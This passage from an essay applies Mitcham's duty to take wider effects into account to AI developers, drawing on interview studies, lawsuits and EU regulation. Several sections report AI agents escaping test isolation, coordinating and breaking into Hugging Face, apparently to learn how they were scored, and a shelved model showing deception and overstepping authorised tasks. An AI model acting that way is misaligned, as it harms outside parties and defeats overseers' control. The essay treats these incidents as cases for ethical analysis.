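Mitcham's views moved in a similar direction. Kline reports in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) that Mitcham, in a 2003 paper, advocated going beyond collective role responsibility, in which scientists as a community accept that they must conduct research responsibly. He wanted scientists and citizens to share co-responsibility through public debate and the assessment of new technologies. The proposal concerned scientists, but it extends easily to engineers.

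Mitcham goes further in the BBVA OpenMind essay. After quoting Whitbeck on special responsibilities, he asks whether it is adequate to limit responsibility by social role when everyone exercises some technological power, by supporting research or by using and depending on its products. He then asks, plainly expecting the answer yes, whether all citizens have become "in some sense engineers", with responsibilities for public safety, health and welfare.

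This partly answers Devon. If citizens are responsible too, they have a reason to take part in decisions as well as a right to. But it does not help the engineer who has nowhere to send a memo, because making citizens responsible does not create a channel to a regulator. It also weakens the link between power and duty by counting dependence as a kind of power. Airline passengers depend completely on the aircraft and can do almost nothing about its design. Their dependence is a reason for the designers to examine the design more carefully, and it would be odd if it made the passengers share the designers' duty.

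Mitcham's closing example, Spider-Man, actually suggests a special duty. Peter Parker cannot lead an ordinary life because he has powers that other people lack. He could lead one if everyone in New York had the same powers.

Extending the duty to everyone removes the engineer's special duty only if everyone shares it equally, and Mitcham says only that everyone exercises these powers "to some degree". A driver might reasonably be expected to think about exhaust when choosing a car, and the engine's designer to think about it much harder and with better instruments. Co-responsibility then leaves engineers with a larger share of the duty, and perhaps with the extra task of informing citizens, who cannot consider a danger that nobody has told them about.

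### Where the sides part

Devon's remark that there is no point in making ethical judgments in a state of "reparable ignorance" suggests a possible threshold for the duty. Engineers would break the duty if they overlooked something they could have found out with effort proportionate to the stakes, so the designer of a chemical plant would have to look further than the designer of a garden footbridge. For the duty to add anything to competence, the threshold must be higher than what any competent engineer would check anyway, but Mitcham does not say how much higher.

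Who bears the duty depends on where it comes from. Suppose an accountant at the factory grew up nearby and knows about the wells. If the duty belongs to the role of engineer, the accountant does not have it. If it comes from knowledge and the power to affect people, the accountant has at least part of it, and an engineer who does not know about the wells and could not have found out has less of it. Mitcham's argument from power points towards the second view, although he addresses the duty mainly to engineers.

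The two sides disagree most sharply about authority. Taking the wells into account means being ready to change the design because of them, which an engineer with no say over the design cannot do. Smith makes a similar allowance in the Sleipner case. He holds the engineers responsible for their mistakes but thinks that economic and corporate pressures made them less suitable targets for blame and liability than their company.

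Whitbeck accepts that an organisation can reassign an official task from one employee to another, but argues that whoever holds a job keeps a professional responsibility to point out safety problems. The duty of an engineer without authority would then be to look, ask and report. The organisation would be responsible for the rest, including providing someone able to act on the report. On that view, the writer of the Applegate memo fulfilled his duty, and the failure was that of the people who provided no one to act on it.

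## What the duty implies for people who build AI systems

Mitcham has written about AI, though apparently without mentioning the duty plus respicere. In *AI's Wave*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2024, he and Lukas Fuchs reviewed *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. East China Normal University's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announces a lecture by Mitcham on the same book in June 2024.

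Suleyman argues that containing AI looks impossible because it is so general and spreads so cheaply, but that people must do it anyway. Mitcham and Fuchs find his warning compelling but many of his remedies naive. He wants an Apollo programme for AI safety. They reply that making AI safe across the world is more like ending poverty than landing on the Moon, daunting as that was. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous developments everywhere.

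Suleyman uses "pessimism aversion" for the habit of dwelling on a technology's benefits and looking away from its risks. This is close to Mitcham's older concern, since someone with the habit takes less into account. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman has the habit too. Their review is mostly about governments and humanity at large and gives a working engineer little guidance.

The philosopher Shane Epting comes closest to applying the duty to AI. In *Automated Vehicles and Transportation Justice* (2019), he criticizes philosophers for concentrating on how driverless cars should behave in imaginary crashes and neglecting people who depend on buses. In his last paragraph, he takes one idea from Mitcham's chapter, that engineers must widen their outlook to account for actual conditions. He applies it to the professionals who will bring automated vehicles into cities, and adds that their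 work never ends because cities keep changing.

Epting also offers an order of priority, which the duty lacks. Vulnerable people come first, followed by the general public, the nonhuman world, future generations, and historic and cultural artefacts. Planners may depart from this order in the short term if that helps them follow it in the long run. A city that paid for driverless lanes while people without cars still struggled to get to work would have its priorities wrong. Epting's ranking is not based on Mitcham's work.

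Epting writes for planners and engineers who introduce vehicles. Neither he nor Mitcham extends the duty to people who design and train AI models, but Mitcham's argument from growing power fits them rather well. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of numbers, so developers depend on tests. One company's model can also affect people in many countries at once.

### What AI developers take into account

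For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) asked six AI developers at five companies how they dealt with ethics. All six thought ethics useful to their organisation but said that their development practices did not take it into account. They thought of harm mainly as physical harm, often ignored effects on society or on a wider system, and ultimately left responsibility with the user.

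A second study, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), reports interviews with eight people on three healthcare projects. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation. Its data analyst saw that the tool might change how a region distributed its funds, or lead a school to do something useless, but discounted these effects, saying that "no one is going to die because of it". Other developers worried about social effects but had no means of addressing them.

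Fourteen interviews are too few to represent an industry, and the industry has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI commercially. In studies published up to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Later studies describe specialist jobs, routine tests for bias, and teams that consider marginalised groups while still deciding what problem a system should solve. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

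Deng and colleagues also found that training and organisational support lag behind this awareness. Their evidence is mostly developers' own accounts, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, and developers who have learned to talk about fairness may not build fairer systems.

The most recent evidence concerns AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and can operate other software. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM, all of whom had worked on reducing their products' risks. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the ranking. Fourteen cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 cited whether people would adopt it, and 11 cited regulation. Developers put such product and business risks ahead of wider ones such as job losses and users' privacy. Fifteen described risks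 that came from another team's components or lay outside what they saw as their responsibility. One of them, a self-described "tech guy", said regulatory matters were "not really my concern".

These priorities resemble Edison's resolution to ask customers what they want. Outsiders benefit when customers happen to share their interests, as when clients worry that an agent will pass people's ID numbers to other software. A clerk whose job the agent takes over is not a customer and gets no such protection. Some precautions help everyone, such as making an agent's actions reversible or having it ask permission before it deletes anything. But 12 of the 35 developers said precautions could make an agent perform worse, and 22 said they added engineering costs.

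Optimism about AI does not fully explain why wider effects rank low. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 46 percent of the AI practitioners surveyed judged AI's present effect on society to be negative, as did 83 percent of the public. The paper suggests that practitioners who hold this view may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. Even if they chose their careers with society in mind, the duty also requires them to consider it when they design systems.

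### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

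Testing of this kind is engineering design research, the subject of the chapter in which Mitcham named the duty. This is usually the safest stage for outsiders, because a scale model of a bridge that collapses in a laboratory hurts nobody outside it. But in July the test itself harmed another company. If the duty depends on how far the effects of someone's work reach, it has to begin at the research stage, even for an AI model that nobody intends to sell.

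Isolating a cybersecurity test is ordinary competence, like checking the joints at the Hyatt Regency. The duty would also require testers to ask whom the agents could reach if the isolation failed, and who would warn those people. Testers would also have to consider what many agents might do together, since testing one agent reveals little about how 1,200 would behave in contact with each other.

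Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the July break-in is now a question for a court. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". Whatever the court decides, anyone who runs a similar test from now on has been warned that such an attack can happen.

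European law may not cover the test. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

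One could argue that a test takes place in real-world conditions once the agents are running on another company's computers. The lawyers could answer that OpenAI meant the agents to stay isolated, and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was. The Commission has not accepted that the matter is closed. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

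The duty adds to the law here because developers owe outsiders the same attention whichever reading of the exemption prevails. But it does not specify how secure the isolation must be. Somebody has to write that standard, and a regulator can enforce it in a way that nobody can enforce a moral duty.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

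OpenAI's decision to change a release shows that it acted on the test results, but is weaker evidence that the company considered a wide range of effects. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why people abandon AI systems or never build them, lists ethical reasons that include fear of harm to society, such as job losses, and objections to a system's purpose, such as weapons. Deception is a more immediate problem for the company because a model that deceives its users is a bad product. A company that cared only about its customers might also have shelved the model.

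Alignment tests are also incomplete. They examine how a model behaves, but not what will happen to people whose work it takes over or what a company should be allowed to do with a shelved model on its own premises. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the second question urgent, because a model withheld from customers can still have effects outside the company. The duty gives developers a reason to ask both questions, which they might otherwise skip after a satisfactory test score.

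Developers cannot use the duty to determine how much deception is too much. Delay also has drawbacks, including for people the model would have helped, and a developer who takes more into account has to consider those too. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Two developers could consider the same things and still disagree about whether the releases are slow enough.

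### What one developer can do

Few developers decide whether their company releases a model. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) sorts the ethical questions about software by who should answer them, using the example of a robot that cares for the elderly. Society decides through politics whether robots should do such work. Managers decide whether to build one, a project team decides what it should be able to do, and developers decide how to build each feature. If the robot needs video to interact with a patient, the developers may be able to design it not to store the video.

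Gogoll and colleagues do not expect developers to settle whether robots should look after old people at all. But a developer who realises that those higher up may have overlooked a major ethical issue has a duty to find out. This puts a workable limit on the duty plus respicere and suits someone without authority over the product. It works less well when levels of decision-making overlap. For example, how to isolate a test seems like a question for developers, but in July the answer became a matter for courts and regulators.

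Simply telling developers to consider more may achieve little. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, already says that they should "reflect upon the wider impacts of their work", which is close to the duty plus respicere. Gogoll and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues told some participants to consider that code when deciding what to do in hypothetical cases. The instruction had no observed effect. Gogoll and colleagues instead want development teams to discuss ethical questions as part of their work. This approach has much in common with midstream modulation.

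Developers can also act together on matters that none of them controls. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter fits Mitcham's idea of co-responsibility because it would move the decision from the companies to public authorities. But Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any international body could do the job. The duty does not require anyone to sign, since an employee could look just as far ahead and refuse out of concern for patients waiting for treatments that faster AI might find.

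Raising concerns from inside a company carries risks. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also said they feared that what OpenAI said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

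These accounts do not establish who is right. The duty supports consulting an outside evaluator, who may see what employees have stopped noticing. It does not entitle researchers to disclose whatever they know, because taking more into account is different from telling more people, and some details about a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. A company that employs people to talk to evaluators could avoid part of this conflict by writing down what those employees may share and whom they can go to when they think the rule is wrong.
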